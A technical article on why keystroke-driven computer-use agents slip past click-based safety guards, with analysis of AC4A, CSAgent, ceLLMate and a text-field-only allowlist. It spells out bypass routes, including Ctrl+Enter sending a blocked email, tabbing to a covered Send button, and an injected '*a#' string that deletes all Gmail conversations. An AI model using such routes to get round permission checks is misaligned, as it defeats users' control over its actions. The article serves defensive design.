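A confirmation dialog might not stop a sequence of keystrokes from deleting something. W3C's guide says that when a button opens a dialog, the focus moves inside the dialog. If a page puts the focus on the dialog's "Delete" button, one Space opens the dialog and a second Space confirms the deletion. Putting the focus on "Cancel" would prevent this, but the application's developer decides where the focus goes.

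Accessibility rules make it likely that an agent can reach almost any control this way. *Make every action keyboard operable*, a guide to accessible web pages, explains that the web accessibility guidelines require a keyboard equivalent for every mouse action. On a page that meets this requirement, an agent with only the standard navigation and activation keys can do everything an agent with a mouse can do.

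Tab can do more than move focus. It accepts an edit in Emarsys's software, completes a file name in many terminals and inserts an indent in most code editors. Some forms save a field as soon as it loses focus, so tabbing out of the field also saves it. In a Windows dialog, a control can process Tab itself, and focus then moves only if the control moves it.

### Which keys are safe without knowing the focus

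None of these keys is safe in every context. Enter is the most dangerous because it can submit, send, confirm or run something, and the user often can't reverse the result. Delete and Backspace are safe when they remove one character from a text field, but not when files are selected. Space is harmless in text but can be as consequential as Enter when a button has focus. Escape more often prevents an action than causes one, but it can lose unsaved work or interrupt a process.

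Tab is the best candidate to allow unconditionally because its usual effect is easy to reverse, but it also determines where the next keypress goes. An agent that is allowed to press Tab but not Enter or Space has few ways to activate the controls it reaches. If either of those keys is also allowed, the agent can reach and activate most buttons on the page, so a developer has to assess these keys together.

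Even without Enter, Delete, Escape, Tab and Space, an allowlist can be unsafe, depending on which control has focus. Programmers can assign a letter to a button in a Windows dialog, and pressing that letter alone can press the button if the focused control doesn't use letters itself. A "Y" meant for a text field could therefore answer "Yes" to a question. The arrow keys can also change a setting, because moving to another radio button in a dialog can select it.

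A rule for any of these keys needs to specify which element must have the focus. For example, a guard could allow Backspace only in a text field that the harness has just focused, or Enter only in a multi-line field of a program where it always starts a new line. The harness has to check this condition immediately before the first press and again before each repetition, because a press may move the focus.

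## How keyboard shortcuts trigger commands

A keyboard shortcut, or accelerator, is a chord or key sequence that an application or operating system binds to a command. Enter and Space usually act on the focused control, but a shortcut can run a command that has no visible control. To predict the result, a guard has to identify which program will respond to the shortcut and which command it currently runs in that program.

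### Accelerator tables and hotkeys on Windows

Many Windows programs keep their shortcuts in an accelerator table, which pairs each chord with a number that identifies a command. According to Microsoft's *About Keyboard Accelerators*, the program passes incoming keyboard messages to the Windows function `TranslateAccelerator`, which compares them with the table. If a chord matches, the function sends the command's number to the code that runs the window.

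Suppose a text editor assigns the number 101 to both Ctrl+S and the Save item in its File menu. When an agent presses Ctrl+S, the editor receives a message containing command 101 and saves the file without opening the menu. Clicking Save produces the same message, except for a flag that records whether it came from a shortcut or a menu.

A menu item and its shortcut share a number, so disabling the menu item also disables the shortcut. But Microsoft's *Accelerator Editor (C++)*, a guide for programmers, says an accelerator table can also define shortcuts for commands that have no object in the user interface. Disabling every menu item and button would leave those shortcuts working.

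A program can also switch tables while it runs, or build a new one from the user's settings. A drawing program could use one table while the user edits shapes and another while they edit text, so the same chord would run different commands in the same window.

Hotkeys work even when another program is in front. According to Microsoft's *RegisterHotKey function (winuser.h)*, Windows compares each keypress with all registered hotkeys and notifies the program that registered the match. If a screen recorder has registered Alt+B, an agent that presses Alt+B in a browser may start a recording. A screenshot of the browser might not show that the recorder was running.

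### Ctrl+Alt+Delete and other reserved chords

Windows reserves Ctrl+Alt+Delete so that no application can intercept it. This protects people from fake login screens, because a fake can't stop the shortcut from opening the real one. According to Microsoft's *Why is Control-Alt-Delete the secure attention sequence (SAS)?* (2005), the designers of Windows NT 3.1 chose it because it was the only combination they found that existing applications weren't already using. Before that, Ctrl+Alt+Delete restarted the computer.

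Winlogon, the part of Windows that handles logins, reserves the chord by registering it before any other program can, according to Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*. When someone presses it, Winlogon switches to a separate desktop for login and other secure dialogs. Ordinary programs can't send input to that desktop, so an agent that runs as one can't press its buttons.

Ordinary programs can't trigger Ctrl+Alt+Delete by simulating keypresses. An emulated USB keyboard such as HIDAgent can, so a guard on its control computer needs a rule for that shortcut.

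Chords that contain the Windows key are reserved less strictly. Microsoft tells developers to leave them to the operating system, but a program can still use one. Microsoft (2007) warned that such a program would probably conflict with a later version of Windows, because Microsoft regularly adds Windows-key shortcuts. A guard can avoid tracking these changes by refusing every Windows-key chord that the task doesn't need.

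### Menu shortcuts on a Mac

Apple calls the shortcuts for menu items and buttons key equivalents. Ammon and Ledet (2010), in *Key Event Handling in Cocoa Applications*, a talk by two Apple engineers, explained how a Mac application looks for one. The order depends on the modifiers:

- If the chord contains Cmd or Ctrl, the application first checks the controls in the active window and then the main menu. The focused control receives the chord as ordinary input only if neither has used it.
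- If the chord contains neither, the focused control receives it first. The application checks for key equivalents only if that control, and the views that contain it, don't handle the key.

A program could use N alone as the shortcut for "New note". Pressing N would then type a letter when a text field had focus and could create a note when a list had focus.

This order has exceptions. Tietze (2025) reported one in the Mac's standard text view, in *NSTextView Bypasses performKeyEquivalent Check for Backspace and Option-Backspace*. A developer who tests a guard only with letter keys would miss it.

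Ammon showed that the command a key equivalent triggers can change with the active window. In his demonstration program, Cmd+I opened information about a file while the file list was active. After he opened the file, Cmd+I made text italic, because the new window had a pop-up menu with that shortcut. When he returned to the list, Cmd+I opened file information again. A guard that read the menus only once, when the program started, would have the wrong command for one of the two windows.

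Mac programs can register hotkeys too, and these take precedence over the active application's shortcuts. Ammon noted that macOS allowed a program to register the letter N alone as a hotkey and receive every N the user typed in any application, though he called this rude.

### Browsers and web pages

A web page can respond to keys through a listener, a function that the browser calls when a key event reaches the page. The listener receives the key and its modifiers, and can run any of the page's code, such as a request to delete a record. It can respond to keys pressed anywhere on the page, so the command doesn't need a button or a focused field.

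A listener can also cancel the browser's own response to a key. In *Keypress event for ctrl+key and/or ⌘+key?*, Kasting (2009) gave the example of Ctrl+B, which showed or hid the bookmark bar in Chromium. A page with a text editor could use the shortcut for bold text instead.

Browsers handle a few shortcuts without passing them to web pages. Kačmarčík (2017), in *Intent to Implement and Ship*, listed those that Chrome normally withheld from pages, which open and close tabs and windows: Ctrl+T, Ctrl+W and Ctrl+N, with or without Shift, and the same combinations with Cmd instead of Ctrl on a Mac. At the time, Safari withheld more shortcuts than Chrome, and Edge withheld none of the ones on Chrome's list.

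Mozilla reserved such shortcuts in Firefox for two main reasons. A page that captured them could trap a person who can't use a mouse, and some sites tested mainly in Chrome were disabling them in Firefox by accident. Mozilla didn't reserve every browser shortcut because that would have broken many existing sites. Mozilla explains that users can also change a permission that controls whether a particular site may override keyboard shortcuts.

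Chrome also handles its reserved shortcuts differently in fullscreen. Kačmarčík proposed that Chrome send them to fullscreen pages, since games and remote-desktop pages need them, and Chromium's *Revert 3c7af99, but keep only IsReservedCommandOrKey change* kept that part of the resulting code. Ctrl+W normally closes a tab, but in a fullscreen remote-desktop page it may go to a program on the remote computer, such as the text editor Emacs, where it cuts the selected text.

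### Which program receives a chord first

When a harness simulates a keypress on a desktop where a web page is active, the key can pass through six stages:

1. The operating system acts on the chords it reserves.
2. If a running program has registered the chord as a hotkey, the operating system sends it to that program.
3. Otherwise, the browser receives the chord and acts on it if it is one of the browser's reserved shortcuts.
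4. The page's listeners run.
5. The focused control responds, for example by inserting a letter, unless a listener has cancelled that response.
6. If nothing has used the chord, the browser checks its remaining shortcuts.

Once one stage has used a chord, later stages usually don't receive it. A guard inside the page can't stop Ctrl+W in an ordinary Chrome tab, because the browser closes the tab at stage 3.

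On a Mac, a background program can use an event tap to receive keyboard events before the active application does. Once macOS delivers an event, other software can do little about it unless the application provides a way to intervene, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *An A to Z of keys and keyboards* (2022). A guard outside both the harness and the application would therefore have to use a tap or something similar. Its developer should check that the harness's simulated events pass through the tap.

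The last two stages explain why some browser shortcuts depend on focus. According to *OS X keyboard handling*, an old Chromium design document, Cmd+Left goes back one page unless a text field or the address bar has focus. In a text field, it moves the cursor to the start of the line. An agent that presses Cmd+Left while correcting a form could therefore leave the page if the field has lost focus. Backspace once posed the same risk.

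A harness that injects keys directly into a page skips the first two stages, so Alt+Tab won't switch windows even if the guard allows it. If the developer later moves the agent to a harness that simulates input for the whole desktop, an allowed Alt+Tab will start switching windows.

### One chord, several commands

Google publishes a list of shortcuts for Gmail, and Microsoft does the same for one of its mail apps. The table compares what four chords do in these programs with what they usually do in Chrome on Windows and in Emacs.

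| Chord | Chrome | Gmail, while writing | Microsoft's mail app | Emacs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+A | Selects everything on the page | Selects the message text | Archives from the message list; selects all in a message | Moves to the start of the line |
| Ctrl+F | Searches the page | Searches the page | Flags the message | Moves forward one character |
| Ctrl+U | Shows the page's source code | Underlines text | Marks the message as unread | Sets a count for the next command |
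| Ctrl+W | Closes the tab | Closes the tab | Not listed | Cuts the selected text |

Some harnesses, including Steel's, press Ctrl+A to select the old contents of a field before typing. The shortcut is harmless in most programs, so a developer might allow it everywhere, but in Microsoft's mail app it would archive a message if the message list had focus.

Users can change what a shortcut does. On a Mac, they can assign their own shortcuts to menu items, and Apple's *Setting a Menu Item’s Key Equivalent* (2014) explains that these can replace the ones the developer chose. Gmail also lets users assign new keys to its commands. A guard that relies on the published list will then have the wrong meaning for both the old key and the new one.

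Shortcuts also vary by language. In the Spanish version of Microsoft Word, Ctrl+S underlines text and Ctrl+G saves the file, after the Spanish words *subrayar* and *guardar*. An agent that presses Ctrl+S there leaves the document unsaved and may underline part of it. Google warns that Gmail's shortcuts don't work with every language or keyboard.

New versions can add a command to a key that previously did nothing. In Gmail, the letter B snoozes a conversation, which removes it from the inbox until later, but the older "classic" version doesn't have this shortcut. A rule for a chord should therefore specify the focused element, the application, its version and language, and any custom shortcuts.

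### Letters and symbols as shortcuts

An agent that can type only letters, numbers and symbols can still run commands. With Gmail's keyboard shortcuts turned on, E archives a conversation, # deletes it and ! reports it as spam. Most of these single-character shortcuts are off by default.

Suppose an agent tries to search a Gmail inbox for "xerox", but its click misses the search field and leaves the focus on the message list. The X selects the current conversation and the E archives it. The remaining letters may run further commands, depending on what Gmail displays next. Pressing Z undoes the last action, but an agent that doesn't check the result won't detect the mistake.

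Key sequences can affect many messages at once. In Gmail, * followed by A selects all conversations, and # then deletes them. Someone could hide the text `*a#` in an invented order number and instruct the agent to type it. An allowlist for plain English text includes all three characters. Google requires the second key within three seconds of the first, and a harness types much faster than that.

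Gmail's shortcut for sending an email is Ctrl+Enter, or Cmd+Enter on a Mac, and Microsoft's mail app also uses Ctrl+Enter. An allowlist of text characters blocks this shortcut but permits the letters and symbols that archive and delete emails.

#### What WCAG 2.1.4 requires

People trigger these shortcuts by accident too. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's rules for making websites usable by people with disabilities, address the problem in success criterion 2.1.4. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.4 Character Key Shortcuts (Level A)* explains the requirement. If a page has a shortcut made up only of letters, numbers, punctuation or symbols, at least one of these conditions must hold:

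- The user can turn the shortcut off.
- The user can change it to include a key such as Ctrl or Alt.
- The shortcut belongs to a particular control and works only while that control has focus.

The criterion also covers sequences such as G followed by A, and characters that require Shift, such as the question mark. It is set at Level A, the lowest of WCAG's three levels, so even a site that aims only for basic conformance has to meet it.

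Speech input is one reason for the rule. Most speech programs insert dictated words directly into a text field, without simulating keypresses. W3C notes that others, such as Talon Voice, ignore the current focus, and that some of these turn dictation into keypresses. If the focus is in the wrong place, one spoken word can become a series of commands. A harness that types character by character without checking focus can cause the same problem. Playwright's `insert_text` avoids it because it presses no keys.

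WCAG 2.1.4 only partly helps agent developers. A page can meet it with shortcuts that are on by default, as long as the user can turn them off, so the developer has to find and use that setting. List boxes are also exempt because their shortcuts work only while they have focus, so typing "F" in a focused list of countries may still change the selection to Finland.

An agent may also be able to turn the shortcuts back on. Google's instructions for doing this in Gmail are to press the question mark key, press Tab once to reach the "Enable" link, and press Enter. If the guard allows all three keys, the developer can't rely on having turned shortcuts off in the settings.

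### Finding an application's shortcuts

A guard could try to read an application's shortcuts from its menus, which are the best source on a desktop. Microsoft tells developers to include the shortcut in the menu item's text, and Mac menus display it beside the command. If a guard finds "Delete" beside Ctrl+D, it can refuse that key combination or ask the user.

Some commands have no menu item, and a program's menus don't list hotkeys that belong to other programs. On a Mac, some menu items, such as the "Close All" command in Ammon's talk, appear only while the user holds Option. Programs may also fill a menu only when someone opens it or presses a key. The guard would have to read the menus again before each chord, and it would still miss some commands.

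Web pages can declare shortcuts through two HTML attributes. The first, `accesskey`, assigns a character to a link, button or field. The browser activates or focuses that element when the user presses the character with certain modifier keys, usually Alt in Chrome on Windows, Alt+Shift in Firefox on Windows, and Ctrl+Option on a Mac. A guard that finds `accesskey="d"` therefore has to work out the full key combination for the browser in use.

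The second attribute, `aria-keyshortcuts`, tells assistive software which keys activate or focus an element. The shortcut itself depends on a listener written by the page's developer, who has to keep the attribute up to date separately. If the developer moves a dangerous command from D to X in the listener but forgets to update the attribute, a guard that relies on the attribute will block D and allow X.

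Both attributes belong to an element, so they are poorly suited to commands that have none, and many pages don't use them. A guard could look for listeners instead, but finding one doesn't show which keys it responds to. The guard would have to analyse the listener's code, and the keys may depend on the user's settings or on what the page is displaying.

These declarations can justify refusing a chord, but they can't show that an undeclared chord is safe. On a malicious page, even a declared shortcut may not do what its label suggests. If an agent uses an application regularly, a developer can start with the official shortcut list or the application's own help, such as the complete list that opens in Gmail when the user presses the question mark key. The developer can then test the chords the task needs in a copy of the application with disposable data, and repeat the tests after each update.

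## Why checks on buttons and fields miss keystrokes

Many safeguards for agents judge an action by the button, link or field it targets. These element-level checks suit clicks because a click has a location, but a keypress has none and may affect an element other than the focused one, or no element at all.

Suppose a user asks an agent to draft an email and leave it for review. The guard allows the message field and blocks the Send button.

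### From a click to a verdict

If the agent proposes a click on Send, the guard takes three steps:

1. It finds the element at the click's coordinates. In a browser, it can query the page. Elsewhere, it can search the accessibility tree, the description of controls that an application exposes to assistive software.
2. It looks up the permission that this element requires. The Send button requires permission to send email.
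3. It compares this with the permissions the user has granted. The agent may only edit drafts, so the guard refuses the click.

The lookup in step 2 can use images instead of a list of elements. The guard in *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) crops the screenshot around each click and compares the crop with images of permitted and forbidden controls. It also compares the model's stated reasoning with descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable intentions, and it blocks the click if either comparison indicates a risk. The reasoning matters because a Send button looks the same whatever the email contains. In 20 test scenarios with neutral buttons, the guard caught all of the harmful clicks by checking the reasoning and none by checking the images.

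### The same steps for a keypress

In Gmail, Ctrl+Enter sends the email. If the agent presses it while the cursor is in the message field, the three steps go wrong:

1. The keypress has no coordinates, so the guard needs a substitute. The obvious one is the focused control, which is the message field.
2. The message field requires only permission to edit drafts.
3. The agent has that permission, so the guard allows the keypress and the email goes out.

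The guard followed its rules correctly but applied them to the wrong element. A click normally acts on the element under the cursor, but pressing Enter in the subject field of an ordinary web form may make the browser click the form's default button, which could be Send. Ctrl+Enter may not involve a button at all, because a key listener can call the page's sending code directly. The guard could then search the whole page and find no element to check. It could block the message field instead, but then the agent couldn't write the draft.

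Only half of the guard by Liu and colleagues could work on keypresses. A keypress has no click location to crop an image around, so the guard could check only the model's reasoning. That might catch a stated plan to send an email, but it would not catch a mistake, such as pressing Enter to start a new paragraph in a program where Enter sends the message, because the model's reasoning would be harmless. Liu and colleagues also note that their check on clicks can't detect harm in typed text.

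### Covering forbidden elements

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents an access-control system for agents that use web pages or call APIs, the interfaces programs use to request operations from each other. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read a year's events includes every month in it.

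For web pages, AC4A uses a configuration file of selectors, which are patterns that identify elements by their attributes or text. The file links each selector to a resource and an action. In the file for Outlook Calendar, for example, an element with the text "New event" requires permission to create events. Other entries read the displayed month from the page, so the calendar grid requires one permission when it shows June and another when it shows July.

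AC4A works out which permissions each matching element requires. If the user hasn't granted all of them, it covers the element with a solid dark box marked with an X. It repeats this whenever the page or the permissions change, so most of the check happens before the agent acts. The model can't read the covered content in its screenshot, and a click there should land on the box.

Elements that match no selector require no permission, which makes the file a denylist. Sharma and Grossman chose this default because most elements, such as headings and logos, contain nothing to protect. But if a website changes its code and a selector stops matching, the element it protected becomes available to the agent. Sharma and Grossman wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's help and consider the upkeep of such files AC4A's most significant practical limitation. Permissions can also be too broad. If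 a user lets the agent modify one event, the agent could use the same permission to delete another event on that day.

In the first of the evaluation's two case studies, an agent could play tic-tac-toe freely but needed permission to read or delete the history of earlier games. With only read permission, it could see the history, but the delete buttons stayed covered.

The second case study was a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent started with no permissions. When the user granted read access for June 2026, that month's calendar appeared, but July and the controls for creating events stayed blocked. The agent needed the user's permission for the specific flight before booking it, and a separate permission to read the credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand and reported no rates for attacks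 blocked or tasks completed, so the case studies show only that the mechanism can work on real websites.

AC4A's browser agent writes Python code that uses PyAutoGUI, which can press keys as well as click. AC4A checks the elements on the page, but the AC4A paper does not discuss keyboard input or describe any check on the keys in that code.

### Rules on the code behind a button

When someone taps a button in an app, the app runs an event handler, a function the developer linked to the button. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that attaches its rules to such functions.

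During development, a language model searches an Android app's source code for event handlers and records which interface element triggers each one. A code-analysis program then traces the other functions that each handler calls. The model uses this information to rate the risk of each function and write rules for those that are safe only under certain conditions.

The rules depend on why the user wants the function to run. In the paper's example of sending email, a new message requires finished content and recipients that the user has provided. An existing draft must be valid, and an automatic reply requires that the original message isn't spam.

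When the agent proposes a tap, CSAgent finds the element at the target coordinates, identifies the function behind it and checks the rules. If a rule fails, CSAgent asks the user or guides the agent in trying again. A separate language model works out the purpose of the user's request while the agent starts on the task, so much of that model's running time adds no delay.

#### The tests

Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks, each with a different type of interface.

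| Benchmark | How the agent acts | Attacks that succeed without CSAgent | Attacks that succeed with CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Text commands | Not reported | 0.11% |
| AgentDojo | API calls | 47.18% | 1.97% |
| AndroidWorld | Phone interface | Not reported | 1.21% |

The CSAgent paper reports that the system blocks more than 99.36% of attacks, adds 6.83% to the running time and reduces utility (the agent's ability to complete its tasks) by 9.33%. These figures are averages of widely varying results. The first is based on the geometric mean of the three attack success rates, 0.64%, which the very low AgentBench rate pulls down. The ordinary average is 1.10%, so CSAgent blocked about 98.9% of attacks by that measure.

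The added time was under 5% on AgentBench and AndroidWorld but 48.46% on AgentDojo. The arithmetic mean would be at least 16%, so the 6.83% is probably a geometric mean too. Utility also fell by under 5% on the first two benchmarks and by more on AgentDojo, where many tasks depend on emails and web pages that the authors treated as untrusted. Their tests ended a task at the first refusal, but a real user could have approved the action and let the agent continue.

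AgentDojo contains actual prompt injections. For the other two benchmarks, the CSAgent evaluation paired user requests with actions that didn't match them and counted how many CSAgent allowed. This tests the rules, but not whether an attacker could get around them, for example with a keypress. After one round of revisions to the rules, CSAgent blocked every attack on these two benchmarks, but the same attacks had already exposed the gaps in the rules.

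Of the three benchmarks, only AndroidWorld tests the link between interface elements and functions, because agents on the other two name the command or function directly. CSAgent's analysis found 1.93 times as many elements as one earlier tool and 4.12 times as many as another, though each earlier tool found some elements that CSAgent missed. Gong and colleagues don't describe a similar link between keypresses and functions.

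#### What a phone benchmark can show

*AndroidWorld* (2024) lets an agent tap, long-press, scroll, enter text, open apps, go back and return to the home screen. Its only action for pressing a single keyboard key is `keyboard_enter`. The action list in *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents* (July 2026) still has only that key and no modifier-key combinations.

Benchmarks for other devices offer more keyboard actions. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests desktop agents that have one action for single keys and another for shortcuts. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) describes the actions in WebArena, a benchmark of websites. These actions include key combinations and a typing action that can also press Enter.

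AndroidWorld can test whether a guard connects a tapped button to the right function and how often the guard's rules obstruct useful work. It could also test Enter in phone apps, although CSAgent's results don't report Enter separately. In AndroidWorld, the agent can't propose Ctrl+Enter, Escape, Delete on a group of files, or Tab followed by Space, so the benchmark can't test how a guard handles them, and the 1.21% success rate isn't evidence about desktop shortcuts.

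### The mail draft in both designs

With AC4A, a configuration file could link the message field to permission to edit drafts and the Send button to permission to send them. If the user grants only permission to edit, AC4A covers the Send button with a box that catches clicks. But if the agent presses Ctrl+Enter in the message field, the page's listener receives the keys and sends the email without using the button, so the box doesn't stop it.

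The agent may also be able to use the covered button from the keyboard. A button can still receive keyboard focus when a box is drawn over it, so the agent could reach Send with Tab and press Space. AC4A could prevent this by also disabling the button, but Sharma and Grossman don't say whether it does. Even if the button is disabled, Ctrl+Enter might still send the message.

Suppose the mail program is an Android app on a tablet with a keyboard, and CSAgent has linked the Send button to the function `send_email`. If the agent taps Send, CSAgent compares that function's rules with the user's request. The user asked only for a draft, so the tap should fail the check.

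CSAgent needs coordinates to start its lookup, and Ctrl+Enter has none, so the outcome depends on what CSAgent does by default when a lookup fails. When it can't find a function, it is designed to ask the user or have the agent plan again. If a developer applied that default to keypresses, CSAgent would stop the email, but it would also interrupt every harmless keypress. If the developer let unmatched keypresses through, the email would go out. It would also go out if the developer used the focused element instead of coordinates, because CSAgent would then apply the rules for editing text.

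### Four possible repairs

The table shows how four repairs would handle three keypresses that send the draft, assuming the email page is an ordinary web form and Send is its default button.

| Keypress | Look up the focused control | Treat Enter as a click on the default button | Attach rules to handlers | Check the resulting request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space, with focus on Send | Blocks it | Misses it | Blocks it if the guard knows the button's handler | Blocks it |
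| Enter in the subject field | Misses it | Blocks it | Blocks it if the guard knows the form's handler | Blocks it |
| Ctrl+Enter in the message field | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks it if the guard knows the shortcut's handler | Blocks it |

#### Look up the focused control

Before each keypress, the guard can use the browser or the accessibility tree to check which control has focus, then apply that control's rule. This catches the agent when it tabs to the Send button and presses Space. It also lets the guard restrict typing to permitted fields.

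A check on buttons and fields depends on the application accurately reporting its controls and which one has focus. AndroidWorld's element descriptions, for example, include whether an element has focus. But a program that draws its own interface, such as a game or a remote-desktop window, may report one large area with no controls inside it. Even a perfect report shows only which control has focus, not what the keypress will do. Enter may press a different button, a shortcut may run a command, or another program may have registered the chord as a hotkey.

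#### Treat Enter as a click on the default button

If focus is in a single-line field, the guard can find the default button of the form or dialog and apply that button's rule to Enter. The guard should also have a rule for forms that submit without a button.

This repair works only with a real form or a standard dialog. Many web applications use generic elements and handle Enter in their own code, so the guard can't find a default button. The guard may also block harmless presses, such as an Enter that confirms a Japanese word or picks a suggestion from a list. It can't detect what other shortcuts do, or whether Enter in a chat box will send the message.

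#### Attach rules to handlers

CSAgent's approach could be extended to the keyboard. If the Send button and Ctrl+Enter both lead to `send_email`, one rule on that function can cover both. The guard can apply the rule in two places.

A check can run before the keypress, but then it has to predict which handler the key will trigger. That depends on which element has focus, the user's settings and the other listeners on the page. Some applications send every shortcut through one listener, which can call the code for sending, archiving and deleting. A rule on that listener would block all of these commands or none.

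The application can also perform the check at the start of `send_email` itself. The check then applies whichever input triggers the function, as long as every route to sending an email calls it. This requires the developer's cooperation, while a check outside the application still requires its source code or a reliable description of its handlers. CSAgent's interface analysis currently covers only Android apps, and the CSAgent paper acknowledges that the need for source code may limit adoption. Neither check covers handlers that the analysis missed or commands belonging to the operating system or another program.

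#### Check the effect

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *ceLLMate* that rules on clicks and keystrokes are brittle because the same input can have many meanings and an agent can reach the same result in many ways. When they blocked an agent from opening a website directly, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result. They instead control an agent's effects by applying rules to HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server.

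Their Chrome extension, ceLLMate, compares each request with a policy for the current task. A request usually shows the operation more clearly than a keypress does. On the software-development site GitLab, for example, a request to a specific address adds an SSH key, a credential for accessing the user's account. In the mail example, ceLLMate could block the request to send the email whether the agent clicked Send, pressed Space or used Ctrl+Enter.

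To do this, it needs an "agent sitemap", a list of the website's requests and what they do. Developers are expected to write these lists, so existing sites would have to add them. The list must distinguish requests that look similar. Many mail sites save a draft to the server every few seconds, so a rule against all requests would stop the agent from drafting.

In the ceLLMate paper's tests, language models chose the right policies for a task more than 94% of the time, leaving some tasks with the wrong restrictions. With suitable policies, ceLLMate blocked prompt injections in the WASP benchmark and increased running time by 7.25% to 15%.

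Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can act only within web pages and can't change browser settings or open local files. This assumption is false for a harness that sends keys to the whole desktop. ceLLMate can't detect effects that produce no request, such as the loss of unsaved text. It also doesn't track where the data in a request came from, so an agent with permission to save drafts could still copy private information into one. Effect-level control is the best of the four repairs for actions on a server, but local actions still need a keystroke guard or a separate control on files and programs.

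### When focus changes after the check

A guard that checks the focused control can approve a keypress that then goes to the wrong control, because focus may move before the key arrives. This can happen between the model's screenshot and the keypress, or between the guard's check and the keypress.

The first delay usually lasts several seconds because the model needs time to reason. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23, on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. For browser agents, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. All ten open-source agents they tested sometimes acted on outdated information. A new dialog can take the keyboard focus well within these delays.

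The second delay can be much shorter. Jiang and colleagues monitored web pages for changes while the model was reasoning and checked the record immediately before each action, which left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. If the guard asks the user for approval, it has to check again after the user answers, or the gap will include the user's response time.

Both papers describe checks designed mainly for clicks. Xu compares the area around the planned click with the earlier screenshot, then compares the rest of the screen. A keypress has no such area, and a move from one field to another may change only the cursor and a thin outline. Screenshots also miss invisible page changes. Jiang and colleagues monitor the page's structure, text, attributes and element sizes, but not focus. A keystroke guard would need to record which window and element have focus when the screenshot is taken, then check immediately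 before the keypress that they still have it. Checks for other page changes can cause false alarms, because advertisements and other widgets often change without affecting the task.

The harness can also tie the keypress to an element. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the three agents that resisted layout changes identified elements by reference, not by coordinates. If the element disappeared, the action usually failed instead of hitting something else. Playwright has a similar command for keys, which focuses a chosen element and then presses the key. But the page may still have changed what the key does in that element.

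Jiang and colleagues propose a browser feature that would close the remaining gap. The agent would submit an action with a condition, and the browser would carry out the action only if the condition still held. For Enter in a form, the condition could specify the focused field and the default button. For Ctrl+Enter, it would also have to specify the command that the page's listener will run, which the browser can't determine from the page's elements.

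## What it costs to allow typing only in text fields

A guard that can't predict what a keypress will do can still restrict where the agent presses keys. Under the text-field rule, an agent may type only while an editable control has focus, and the guard refuses nearly all other keys. The agent can still use the mouse, so it has to click to do whatever it would otherwise have done with Enter, Tab or a shortcut.

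```
permit(key, modifiers):
    control = the control that has focus
    if control is not editable:                      refuse
    if modifiers include Ctrl, Alt, Cmd or Windows:  refuse
    if key produces a character:                     allow
    if key is Backspace, Delete, Left, Right,
              Home or End:                           allow
    otherwise:                                       refuse
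```

The guard allows Shift because capital letters require it, and it has to treat AltGr as part of typing on layouts that use it. The allowlist omits the up and down arrows because they can select a suggestion below the field, though a developer may want them for long texts. Even permitted editing keys can have unexpected effects, as in some mail programs where pressing Backspace in an empty recipient field removes the last recipient.

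The harness may have to change too. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that includes Ctrl+A and Enter in every typing action, so the rule would block all its typing until the developer removed those two steps.

### Detecting an editable control

In a browser, the guard can find the focused element in the page and check three things:

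- **Its type.** A `textarea` accepts text, and so does an `input` element of a type such as `text`, `search`, `email` or `password`. Checkboxes, buttons and sliders can also be `input` elements, but keys operate them instead of entering text.
- **The `contenteditable` attribute.** This makes any element editable, along with its contents. Many online editors use it for formatted text.
- **The `readonly` and `disabled` attributes.** Either one prevents the user from editing an `input` or `textarea`.

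If the focused element is inside an embedded frame, the outer page reports only the frame, so the guard has to repeat the search inside the frame.

In desktop programs, the guard can use each control's role in the accessibility tree, such as "text field" or "button". It also has to check whether the control is read-only, because a "document" may be a letter the user is writing or a PDF they can only read.

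Operating-system interfaces may not show what is inside a web page. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) built a program to record how people use Windows. The system's interfaces showed only the browser's own controls, such as its tabs and address bar, so they added a Chrome extension to record focus and typing within pages. A guard for a whole desktop may need a similar extension.

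Software can apply this kind of test automatically. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MAP, a system that labels recorded actions. MAP counts a keypress as typing only if it enters printable text in an editable element. If Enter or Space activates a button, MAP counts the press as a selection. Because fixed rules assign these labels, the researchers didn't compare them with human judgements, so the error rate is unknown.

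#### Where detection fails

The guard sometimes blocks harmless text by mistake. A selected spreadsheet cell often doesn't count as an editable control until someone starts to edit it, so the guard refuses the first character. The agent can double-click the cell first, but this adds a step for each cell. Whiteboards and design programs may draw their own text on a surface such as an HTML `canvas`, which the guard detects as an image rather than a text field. The same happens with a remote desktop unless the guard runs on the remote computer.

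Other errors let commands through. A terminal may report itself as a text area, even though the agent's typing there is entered as commands. Developers can avoid this by blocking all typing in terminals, as Anthropic's desktop app does. Code editors often collect keypresses in a hidden text field, so the guard allows typing even when the user has turned on a Vim mode, where `dd` deletes a line. A malicious page can cause the same error by making an element editable and attaching a command to each letter.

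### What the rule stops and what it leaves open

The rule blocks single-character shortcuts outside text fields. If an agent's click misses Gmail's search field, for example, the guard blocks the search text, so a letter in it can't trigger the shortcut that archives a conversation. The rule also stops a stray "Y" from answering a dialog, Delete from removing selected files, and Ctrl+Enter from sending a draft.

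Under this rule, an agent can't reach the Send button with Tab and press it with Space, so it has to click the button. The best argument for the rule is that it moves many consequential actions from the keyboard to the mouse, where element-level checks work.

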